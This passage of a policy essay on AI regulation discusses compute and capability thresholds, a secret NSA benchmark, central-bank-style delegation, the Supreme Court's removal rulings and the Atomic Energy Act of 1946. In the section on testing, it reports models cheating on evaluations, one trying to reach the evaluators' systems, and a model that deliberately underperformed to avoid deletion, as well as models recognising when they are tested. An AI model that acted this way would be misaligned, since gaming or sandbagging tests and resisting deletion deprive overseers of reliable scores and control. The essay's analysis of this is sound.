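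Which companies a precise rule covers depends on the figure it uses. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* notes that the draft federal bill shares California's $500 million revenue threshold for "large" developers. The draft also excludes any company with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would therefore not be covered at all, however dangerous its models were. ARI avoids this by using spending instead. It would cover a company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

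Under ARI's version, a company that finished a powerful model and then cut its training budget could drop out of coverage after a year while still running the model. A thief who stole the weights would never be covered, because the thief trained nothing. Company thresholds can also cover too many companies, since a rich company stays above the line after its models have fallen behind. Companies may also try to split into smaller ones to stay below the line, which is why California counts a developer's affiliates.

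A more basic limit of a company trigger is that the state can't use it to decide when to move from collecting reports to blocking a release, because OpenAI always exceeds any plausible size threshold. This kind of trigger suits the first rung, where the law has to identify who must report.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

For the higher rungs, the trigger has to be tied more directly to danger. The most advanced attempts at this are developers' own safety policies. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and nine of them set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections once a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Under OpenAI's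 policy, the test was whether a model gave novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021.

Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" make these thresholds closer to standards than to rules. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. xAI and the coding company Magic relied more on numerical scores. Numbers are easier to check, but a high score on a biology exam does not show that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. Such a score might mainly identify models that are useful to vaccine researchers.

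The baseline also affects how easily a threshold is crossed. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, but a threshold that compares a model with whatever is already available gets harder to cross each time a competitor releases something better. Anthropic's draft scoring system for jailbreaks has this property, since it measures how far an attacker gets beyond existing tools. Ten companies could each add a little to what attackers can do without any of them crossing such a threshold.

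The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results, so it can stay below a threshold by testing badly. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison committed to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing. The policies also covered different dangers. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation, while Meta listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so the same model could cross a threshold at one company but not at the other.

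Governments have begun to supervise these thresholds without setting them. California lets large developers choose their own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter, requiring companies that sign it to use measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a developer from setting only thresholds that its existing model has already passed, though developers may still not obey the thresholds they set.

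### Why a fixed line is hard to keep in place

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

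At that pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If a legislature set a trigger at 100 hours when the best model was at 27, a model would reach it in about seven months. If the trend continued, a law that took effect after Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would apply to models with time horizons about a hundred times as long as when it was written. A reporting threshold at 50 hours would give the state 3.6 months' notice before 100 hours if progress were smooth, but companies release models at intervals, and one new model could pass both thresholds at once.

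A trigger can be relative, covering whichever models match or beat today's best. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models this way and calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". Such a trigger never goes out of date, but it always covers some company, whether or not that company's model is dangerous, and it stops covering a dangerous model once enough competitors pass it.

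Changing the test can also change a model's score. When METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. With a rise that large, a model that scored two hours on the old tasks would score 3.1 on the new ones and could cross a three-hour threshold. Naming one version of the test in the law would prevent this, but the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, so that version would soon have been too easy to distinguish between the best models.

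A model's time horizon depends on how quickly people complete the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the professionals who set the task times have about five years of relevant experience on average. Slower professionals would have made every model's time horizon longer. A long time horizon also doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, since one that can do a week's work repairing accounting software may be no help to someone planning an attack.

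Models can also distort their own scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models cheating in capability tests, and treats the cases it detected as a minimum. When a setup error made a hacking test impossible, one model tried to reach the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. Successful cheating could push a harmless model's score over a trigger threshold, although a model that breaks into the testing system has shown a different kind of danger.

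Deliberate underperformance does the opposite, and models that recognize tests are better placed to underperform. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out the right answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. It also cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

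The 96 percent figure refers to considering that a situation may be a test, which is different from knowing it. A model that suspected a test everywhere would have no special reason to behave worse in real use. Still, the figure weakens any trigger based on good behavior under observation. A rule that allows the release of any model scoring below a set line would grant permission based on an unreliable score. The law could instead count a score in the developer's favor only if the evaluators certify that the model made a genuine effort. That certification would depend on the evaluators' judgment, so the rule would still contain a broad standard.

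### A model just below the line

Suppose the law blocks any model that completes at least 60 of 100 tasks in a state test of hacking ability. A new model completes 57. But during the test, an evaluator sees it enter a simulated hospital network by a method that earns no points, and officials think the model is dangerous.

A model that scores 57 percent on a test with a 60 percent trigger could have fallen short by chance. If its true success rate were 60 percent, it would still score 57 or lower about three times in ten. Officials might therefore want to run the test again with fresh tasks. But if the true rate were 57 percent, officials who could keep retesting would have a better than 80 percent chance of seeing a score of 60 or more within five attempts. A developer allowed to choose which result counts could likewise repeat the test until the model scored below 60. A numerical rule therefore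 has to fix the number of runs as well as the score.

The table compares how a rule, a standard and a hybrid would treat this model and a popular one that scores 75.

| Trigger | Score of 57, officials alarmed | Score of 75, hospitals and banks want the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: block at 60 or above | Officials must allow release or break the law | Officials must block it |
| Standard: block if the danger is "unacceptable" | Officials may block it | Officials may block it or find the danger acceptable |
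| Hybrid: presume danger at 60 or above, unless officials publish reasons to the contrary | Officials may block it if they publish reasons | Officials must block it unless they publish reasons for release |

If the officials are right, the rule gives the wrong result for the first model, but it makes their choice visible because everyone can see that 57 is less than 60. Under the standard, the officials can act at once, but the developer could not have predicted the block, and the officials can use the same freedom to excuse the second model. A standard can also be too narrow. Several current proposals use the word "imminent" to describe the risk, which may exclude a model that makes a serious attack more likely at some point next year.

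Under the hybrid, the number determines who has to justify their position. Officials who block the first model would have to describe what the evaluator saw, perhaps within a week, and the developer could challenge their account in court. Some details would have to stay secret because they would show others how to carry out the attack. The EU's computation threshold already works roughly like this. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

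Officials could weaken the hybrid by publishing the same empty justification every time they depart from the presumption. But outsiders could count the departures and see whom they favored. Developers can still plan around the number if officials set it aside in two cases out of fifty, but if they set it aside in thirty, the law has become a standard.

A hybrid of rule and standard seems best suited to the block on release, where a measurable test exists and officials will face enough cases to build a record. For reporting, a plain rule based on computation and spending is enough, since a developer wrongly covered by it would have to do little more than fill in a form. No test score could justify a takeover by itself, so the best a legislature can write for takeovers is probably a broad trigger with exact limits on time, compensation and procedure.

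### Can a secret trigger support a promise?

The trigger in the June 2026 executive order is a classified benchmark that the public cannot read. The White House limited the benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might never count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part.

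Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the thresholds were also classified, while the wider framework was unpublished but not classified. In September the government released 132 pages of records to the advocacy group Protect Democracy, which had sued for them. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

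Officially, a covered model faces only a voluntary review, but VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders can't tell whom it covers. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

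If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models to pass or fail them, and foreign governments would learn which attacks it fears most. These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they apply less to the topics the test covers and the pass mark. Schools publish both for their exams while keeping the questions secret.

Kaplow classifies a law as a rule or a standard by how much of its content people understand in advance, however it is worded. By that test, an exact but classified score is a rule for the NSA and a standard for a developer that has never seen it. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its own model scored, but it still cannot compare its treatment with a competitor's. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model while approving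 that of a rival in which his family has invested. Secrecy would also hide leniency, because nobody outside would know that a model had crossed the threshold and gone on sale anyway.

The NSA director also controls the threshold and decides who has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have security clearances and take no money from the developers they would assess. But these centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting pressure from senior officials.

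The government could make a partly secret trigger more believable by fixing it before testing a model. The NSA could deposit the threshold with a court or the congressional intelligence committees, and later show them the scores and what officials did about each one. The judges or legislators could then check whether officials had kept to the threshold. The NSA could also publish the kinds of capability it measures, the consequence of crossing the threshold and the number of models that had crossed it. Smaller developers and allied governments would still have to trust the judges or legislators to report whether officials had kept to the threshold.

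## Would an independent authority keep the promise better?

The president can replace the NSA director, who controls the secret threshold. A legislature that distrusts this arrangement could give the decision to someone with less reason to break the promise. Economists call this delegation, and their standard example is the central bank. In most rich countries, politicians do not directly control the bank that sets interest rates.

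### Appointing someone tougher than the government

Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that a government can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation. The public knows this and expects lower inflation, so the government gets a result it could not credibly have promised by itself. Lohmann later added a power to overrule the banker, with a penalty for using it.

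It loses flexibility in return. Suppose that the harm to the country in any year is π² + (y − 3)², where π is inflation and y is how far output is above or below normal, in percent. The 3 is there because the government would like output to be 3 percent above normal, which tempts it to create surprise inflation. Unpredictable shocks, typically of 4 points, also push output up or down, and the bank can offset part of a shock by changing inflation.

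| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Fall in output after a shock of −4 | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 3% | 2 points | 26 |
| A banker who gives inflation three times the weight | 1% | 3 points | 20 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 4 points | 25 |

The tougher banker cuts average inflation from 3 percent to 1, but lets output fall further in a bad year. The banker who cares only about inflation never cushions a shock and does barely better than the government. Rogoff proved the general result that the best banker dislikes inflation more than society does, but not infinitely more.

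In the disclosure game, the state got 6 from seizing a developer that had reported a danger and 4 from keeping its promise. If the decision belonged to an official who disliked takeovers and valued seizure at only 3, that official would keep the promise, the developer would report, and the state would end up with 4 instead of 1. However, the same official might leave a developer alone when only a takeover could prevent a disaster.

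Central bankers mainly need to resist one temptation, but an AI authority would need to resist both intervening too much and intervening too little. Someone chosen because they are reluctant to interfere in private companies may also be reluctant to block a popular model. It may therefore be better to let a safety-minded body decide on blocks and a body more cautious about intervening decide on takeovers.

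### Who can dismiss the delegate?

Bennett McCallum (1995) objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* that delegation only moves the problem. He was criticizing a proposal to give central bankers contracts that penalized them for inflation. A government tempted to create inflation is equally tempted not to enforce the contract. The same applies to Rogoff's banker, since a government that can dismiss the banker once people have agreed their wages is no more bound than before.

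In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, Henrik Jensen (1997) assumed that a government could change the arrangement at that point, but would suffer a loss if it did. How much delegation helps then depends on the size of this loss, and a modest loss leaves part of the problem in place.

In the earlier inflation example, a government without a binding promise chose 4 percent. Suppose a banker holds inflation d points below that and the public expects this. The government would gain d²/2 by dismissing the banker and surprising the public with higher inflation, so it keeps the banker only if dismissal would also bring a loss at least that large. A loss of 2 is enough to protect a banker who holds inflation at 2 percent, but protecting one who holds it at zero takes a loss of 8. By the same logic, a weakly protected AI authority could make small decisions that the president disliked but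 not large ones.

Several safeguards can make an authority difficult to dismiss. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that member states can change only unanimously. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally fills only two seats in four years. Staggered terms would also slow down a president who wanted to take over an AI authority, but a president who only wanted to reverse one decision would look for a quicker way.

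### Have independent central banks kept inflation low?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988, scoring each central bank's independence by its legal and institutional arrangements. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and average inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the scale, averaged about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to do no economic harm.

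Data from sixteen countries are not enough to establish that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms in some countries strongly opposed inflation, and that their political influence explained both the independent central bank and the low inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, studied 62 countries and found no significant effect of independence on inflation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation.

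Legal independence may also differ from independence in practice. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. The average governor in Argentina lasted about a year. This fits McCallum's objection, since a statute offers little protection where governments replace governors whenever they like.

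Later work partly restored the original finding. Klomp and de Haan's *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010) combined 59 studies and found that journals had favored results showing an effect, but that a real effect remained after correcting for this. Garriga and Rodriguez's *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013.

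In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel (2024) used records of meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, along with President Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates, to identify political pressure on the Fed. He found that such pressure raised prices for years without raising output. Nixon did this without firing anyone, so protection from dismissal does not stop every kind of influence.

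Central bank independence probably helps keep inflation down, though by less than the 1993 comparison suggested. This is weaker evidence for an independent AI authority, because its performance would be much harder to measure.

### Two American delegations

Members of Congress agreed in the 1980s that the country had too many military bases, but each fought to save the ones in their own state or district, and for about a decade the Pentagon closed almost none. Congress then handed the choice to a series of temporary commissions. Under the 1990 version of the law, the Pentagon proposed a list, the commission revised it, and the president accepted or returned the whole list. If he accepted it, Congress could not remove individual bases, and the list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days.

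All five lists of military base closures between 1988 and 2005 took effect. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the last one. A member could vote against the closures, tell voters so, and still expect the list to survive.

The commitment held within each round, but it did not oblige Congress to start another. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the commission's list but tried to save jobs at two large air bases by giving their work to private contractors on the same sites. Many in Congress saw this as a way around the commission, and the next round did not take place until 2005. Congress has refused requests for another round since then.

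The Independent Payment Advisory Board did worse. The 2010 health care law created it to limit spending on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. If projected spending grew too fast, its 15 members would propose cuts, which would take effect unless Congress blocked or replaced them. Projected spending never grew that fast. No president nominated any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018.

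The 2010 law was meant to prevent this. It allowed Congress to abolish the board only through a special resolution, passed by three-fifths of each house during a few months in 2017. Congress missed the deadline but repealed the board six months later in an ordinary budget law. If the board's seats were empty, the 2010 law gave its task to the health secretary, so a president could move the power back into the cabinet by nominating nobody.

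The base commissions worked partly because each list spread the losses over many districts and the savings over the whole country. A block on one AI model concentrates the loss on one powerful company, so legislators have no package to accept together. The Medicare board is the closer parallel. An AI authority might also wait for years without a trigger while its opponents kept its seats empty and organized a repeal. The law creating the authority should therefore specify what happens if nobody is appointed, for example by keeping a model that fails its test off the market until the authority can meet.

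### What the Supreme Court left of independence

American law traditionally protected independent agencies by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, without claiming any such reason. The Supreme Court upheld the firings by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which such protections were based. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who use it.

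The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but its reasoning applies much more widely. The majority treated writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court as executive powers. An authority that could forbid a company to release an AI model would almost certainly be using executive power too. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices warned that the president could now fire the heads of many agencies without cause, including those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.

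On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook in August 2025 over alleged false statements in mortgage applications, but she denies committing fraud. The majority held that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to respond first. It did not decide whether the charges justified firing her.

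The Court based the exception on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. It then created a bank under private directors because, in the Court's account, it had to "tie its own hands". The national banks chartered in 1791 and 1816 were similarly independent. Their history also supports McCallum, because Congress let the first charter expire in 1811 and President Jackson vetoed an extension of the second in 1832.

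An AI authority would struggle to claim the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. It suggests that courts may look for a comparable founding-era institution before allowing another, and nothing in the 1790s much resembled an AI safety regulator.

Even the Federal Reserve's protection is under strain. In October Trump set up a committee of three of his officials to hear the charges against Cook. She refused to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). But she was still on the board almost fifteen months after Trump first tried to fire her. Under Kevin Warsh, the chairman Trump chose, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates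 in September although Trump wanted a cut (Rugaber's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)).

Financial markets also help protect the Federal Reserve. The Court released both rulings together, and Courthouse News' *With Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court left no room* quotes a legal scholar who thinks the chief justice may have feared how markets would react to even half an hour of doubt. No comparable group would be watching an AI authority. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that an AI regulator publish all its decisions, so that everyone can see when it departs from its mandate. But according to the paper, a developer that benefits from the arrangement has a reason to stay in it after a breach, even if all developers would do better to leave together.

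The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that Congress could still require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before the agency acts. If the president's party held three of five seats and a block needed four votes, at least one member of the other party would have to agree.

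These rules would guard against overreach but could make forbearance worse. A president who wanted to prevent a block could fire enough members to leave the agency unable to vote. A body that only tests models and reports to Congress might keep its protection, because the majority in *Slaughter* accepted independent agencies that assist Congress with its work. But if the body's report automatically took a model off the market, a court might decide that the body was using executive power.

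*Slaughter* is a ruling about the American Constitution, and other countries remain free to protect their regulators from dismissal.

### Four possible deciders

The table compares four options for who decides on a block or takeover. Capture means that the decider comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

| | Cabinet secretary | Insulated agency | Court | Panel of outside evaluators |
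|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Borrowed from other agencies | Potentially high, but slow to build | Low | High |
| Speed | Hours | Days or weeks | Days, once someone applies | Hours to warn, if already inside the company |
| Access to state secrets | Full | Good, with clearances | Good in a special court | Poor without clearances |
| Risk of capture | High, through lobbying and the president | Moderate to high | Low | High if developers pay |
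| Democratic control | Direct | Indirect | Very weak | Very weak |

A cabinet secretary can act fast and is easy to hold responsible, but shares the president's temptations. For example, the June restrictions on Anthropic came quickly, but reportedly followed a complaint from Amazon's chief executive.

An agency could develop more expertise, but it would start with little. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a study of an OpenAI proposal, observes that the government lacks the model access, testing methods and staff needed for a full evaluation. The agency could get these quickly by working with developers, but it would risk being captured by them. Khan warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which would usually be a developer.

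Speed also depends on what happens while an authority is still deciding. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government's evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline, so cutting the evaluator's budget would be enough to let models through. American drug regulation once had a similar weakness. *Certified Safe (2024)* says a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

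Judges are the best protected of the four, since *Slaughter* does not affect the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. They can also handle secrets, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does when it reviews classified requests for surveillance. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. An AI law could copy this by letting a secretary impose a block at once and requiring a judge's approval within a week. But judges know little about AI models and can act only when someone brings them a case. If the government chose to overlook a failed test, perhaps nobody would have the right to sue.

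Outside evaluators know the most about the models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised these evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that such evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop a system. The researchers want a supervisor with the authority to do so, and would not trust that authority until someone had used or tested it.

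In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) prefers competing private bodies to a central regulator. The government would license these bodies, and developers that opted in to their oversight would gain protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers. Competition could keep costs down and encourage better methods, but it might also let developers choose the most lenient body, a risk Ball tries to limit with safeguards. Khan doubts that only about five leading developers require a private industry of assessors, since government testers might be faster and more independent. The model is unsuitable for emergencies because a company that opts in to private oversight can also opt out.

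No single decision-maker does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. Evaluators could establish whether a model had met the trigger, a secretary could impose the block, and a judge could review it within days. The legislature would still decide on a takeover. But each participant could then blame the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce that risk by recording a named person for every important decision, along with any warnings that person had overruled.

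### Should unelected officials hold this power?

Control of a frontier developer could affect a country's armed forces, its economy and what its citizens can learn from AI. Critics of delegation argue that voters should be able to remove whoever makes such decisions. The majority in *Slaughter* argued more generally that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". It added that agencies insulated from the president often become more dependent on Congress instead of escaping politics.

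Defenders reply that elected officials would still set the goal. Parliament can tell a central bank to keep inflation at 2 percent and let it choose the interest rate. A legislature could likewise define the danger that justifies blocking a model and let experts decide whether a particular model poses it. Elections are also a weak check when voters cannot see the evidence behind a decision, as with Lutnick's in June.

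This reply works better for blocks than for takeovers. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only when they can state a clear goal, and should keep major choices about values and the distribution of wealth for themselves. Whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon is largely a technical question, but AI experts have no special claim to answer the political questions of whether the state should own the company, what it should pay and who may use its models afterward.

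A legislature can also delegate a power and keep an emergency override. The Bank of England has set interest rates independently since 1998, but the Treasury can give it orders in "extreme economic circumstances". The government must put such an order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. The Treasury did not use this power even during the 2008 financial crisis. A similar clause would let ministers publicly overrule an AI authority for up to 28 days without Parliament's approval, and would leave the authority in place afterward.

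## What does the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 show?

In August 1946 the United States put nuclear technology under a new Atomic Energy Commission, whose members the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Commission owned the bomb material and the plants that made it, and decided who could see the research. The Atomic Energy Act is a rare case of Congress deciding how much of a dangerous new technology the state should own.

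### How the Act came about

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program that British and Canadian scientists joined. In May 1945, three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, the secretary of war set up an Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on a law to govern nuclear energy after the war. The committee's draft of the law reached President Truman shortly after the fighting ended, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. It went before Congress in October as the May-Johnson bill, and Truman urged a quick vote.

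General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified that only government control could prevent misuse and that the proposed commission needed sweeping powers. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, accepted the bill with some misgivings. Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it and began to lobby. The bill would have put military officers on the commission alongside civilians and punished breaches of its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine (about $150,000 today, by Garisto's estimate). According to the Nuclear Museum, a group in Chicago enlisted the law professor Edward Levi, who objected that such a law would have the government judge how best to carry out research.

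Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that gave control to civilians, and Truman switched his support to it. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the final text was much stricter about secrecy than McMahon's first draft. The Senate passed the bill on June 1 and the House on July 20, after a debate that *The Manhattan Project* describes as sometimes bitter. Truman signed it on August 1, and on January 1, 1947, the Army handed its plants, laboratories and bombs to the Commission.

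### What the Act contained

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the only lawful owner of any plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Fissionable material meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. The Commission took ownership of all such material, including any that private laboratories might make later, and the previous owners received compensation. Private companies could still mine uranium ore but needed a license to sell it.

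The Act let the Atomic Energy Commission pay companies to operate its plants if they accepted frequent inspections and its security rules. A law on AI could copy this arrangement for its strongest level of state control. The state would own the model weights and data centers, and the company's staff would keep running them under contract. Researchers might be less likely to leave if they kept the same managers and colleagues.

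The Act also created a category of secrets called restricted data. It covered all data about making or using nuclear weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission cleared it for publication. The definition didn't depend on who produced the data, so it could cover a university physicist's own calculations. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

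Congress barred new patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and it revoked existing ones. In Kydland and Prescott's patent example, a government is tempted to withdraw patent protection once the inventions exist. Congress did this openly and compensated the patent owners.

The Act's method of settling compensation could be useful for AI. If the owner of requisitioned property rejected the Commission's valuation, the government paid half that amount and the owner could sue for more. An AI developer's value might triple or collapse within a year, so a dispute over the price of a takeover could last a long time. Under this rule, the owners would have some of the money during the dispute, and the government could take over the developer without waiting for the result.

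Several provisions kept the Commission answerable to elected officials. It could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. If the armed forces objected to one of its decisions about weapons, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the dispute to the president, who made the final decision. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a right to be "fully and currently informed". It had nine members from each house of Congress, with no more than five of the nine from the same party. Companies could also challenge the Commission under the Administrative Procedure Act, a route largely closed to Anthropic in June 2026.

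### Before the industry, after the bomb

In one sense, the Act was state control agreed in advance. No private nuclear industry existed in 1946, although there was plenty of excitement about one. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, recall a Newsweek report on ideas for atomic cars and for clothing with tiny generators to keep the wearer cool. Because nobody had yet built a power station, Congress could set the terms before investors had money at stake. The government had no private plant to seize, and no customers would suffer if it said no, so the temptations that Kydland and Prescott describe were weak.

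The Act set out in advance what would happen once the Commission judged that a civilian use of nuclear energy had become practical. The Commission had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and the president then passed the report to Congress. The Commission could issue licenses only after Congress had been in session for another 90 days, which gave legislators time to forbid the licenses or write new rules.

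The Commission could not license a private activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A reactor that runs on natural or lightly enriched uranium produces plutonium, a fissionable material, so a company could not have owned a normal nuclear power station. Walker and Wellock call the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

But the government already owned the whole program, so the Act was not a promise to take control later. It mostly moved property from the Army to the Commission. The program had begun in wartime, in secret and without a law written for it, so Congress was organizing something that had been improvised. Congress also acted a year after Hiroshima, when nobody could doubt what the technology could do. A ladder for AI would have to provide for taking companies away from private investors, and Congress would have to pass it before any comparable disaster.

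### Whom did the Act restrain?

Companies had to obey the Act, and they stayed out of commercial nuclear power for eight years. At the Joint Committee's 1953 hearings, industry representatives complained that they could make no progress unless Congress eased the limits on information.

The Act did not stop Congress from changing the rules later, and its drafters did not expect it to. Its opening section says that any law on atomic energy "will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". According to the U.S. Code (2009), the official compilation of federal law, Congress amended the section on the Commission's organization in 1947, 1948, 1949, 1950 and 1953. Congress replaced the whole Act in 1954.

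Civilian control of weapons weakened without any amendment. The Act let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary" for national defense. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the military gained custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon from the Eisenhower administration onward, although Congress barely changed this part of the law in 1954. The armed forces still needed the president's authority to use the weapons. This was legal, because Congress had given presidents the choice, but the scientists who had fought to keep the bomb out of military hands lost much of what they had won.

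If an AI law put seized models under a civilian agency but let the president lend them to the Pentagon "as necessary", control could gradually pass to the Pentagon in the same way. A limit on how many models the president could lend, or for how long, would make this harder to do without returning to Congress.

### The broken promise to Britain

The Act restrained presidents in their dealings with Britain, contrary to a promise Roosevelt had made. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the bomb. At Hyde Park in September 1944, they agreed that full collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it.

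Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Churchill lost office that July. Congress had never seen either agreement. The American copy of the Hyde Park document was missing from the files for years. McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that the bill would not have passed in that form if senators had known what Roosevelt had promised.

The Act barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. It also prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its penalties for disclosing restricted data made sharing weapons research very risky. None of these provisions exempted Britain. A separate section gave international agreements priority over the Act, but it covered only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements later approved by Congress, so the wartime promises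 to Britain did not qualify.

In January 1947, the month the Commission took over, a small group of British ministers decided to build their own bomb. Britain tested it in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Congress changed the law. American policy had helped produce another nuclear power, although Britain might well have wanted its own bomb anyway.

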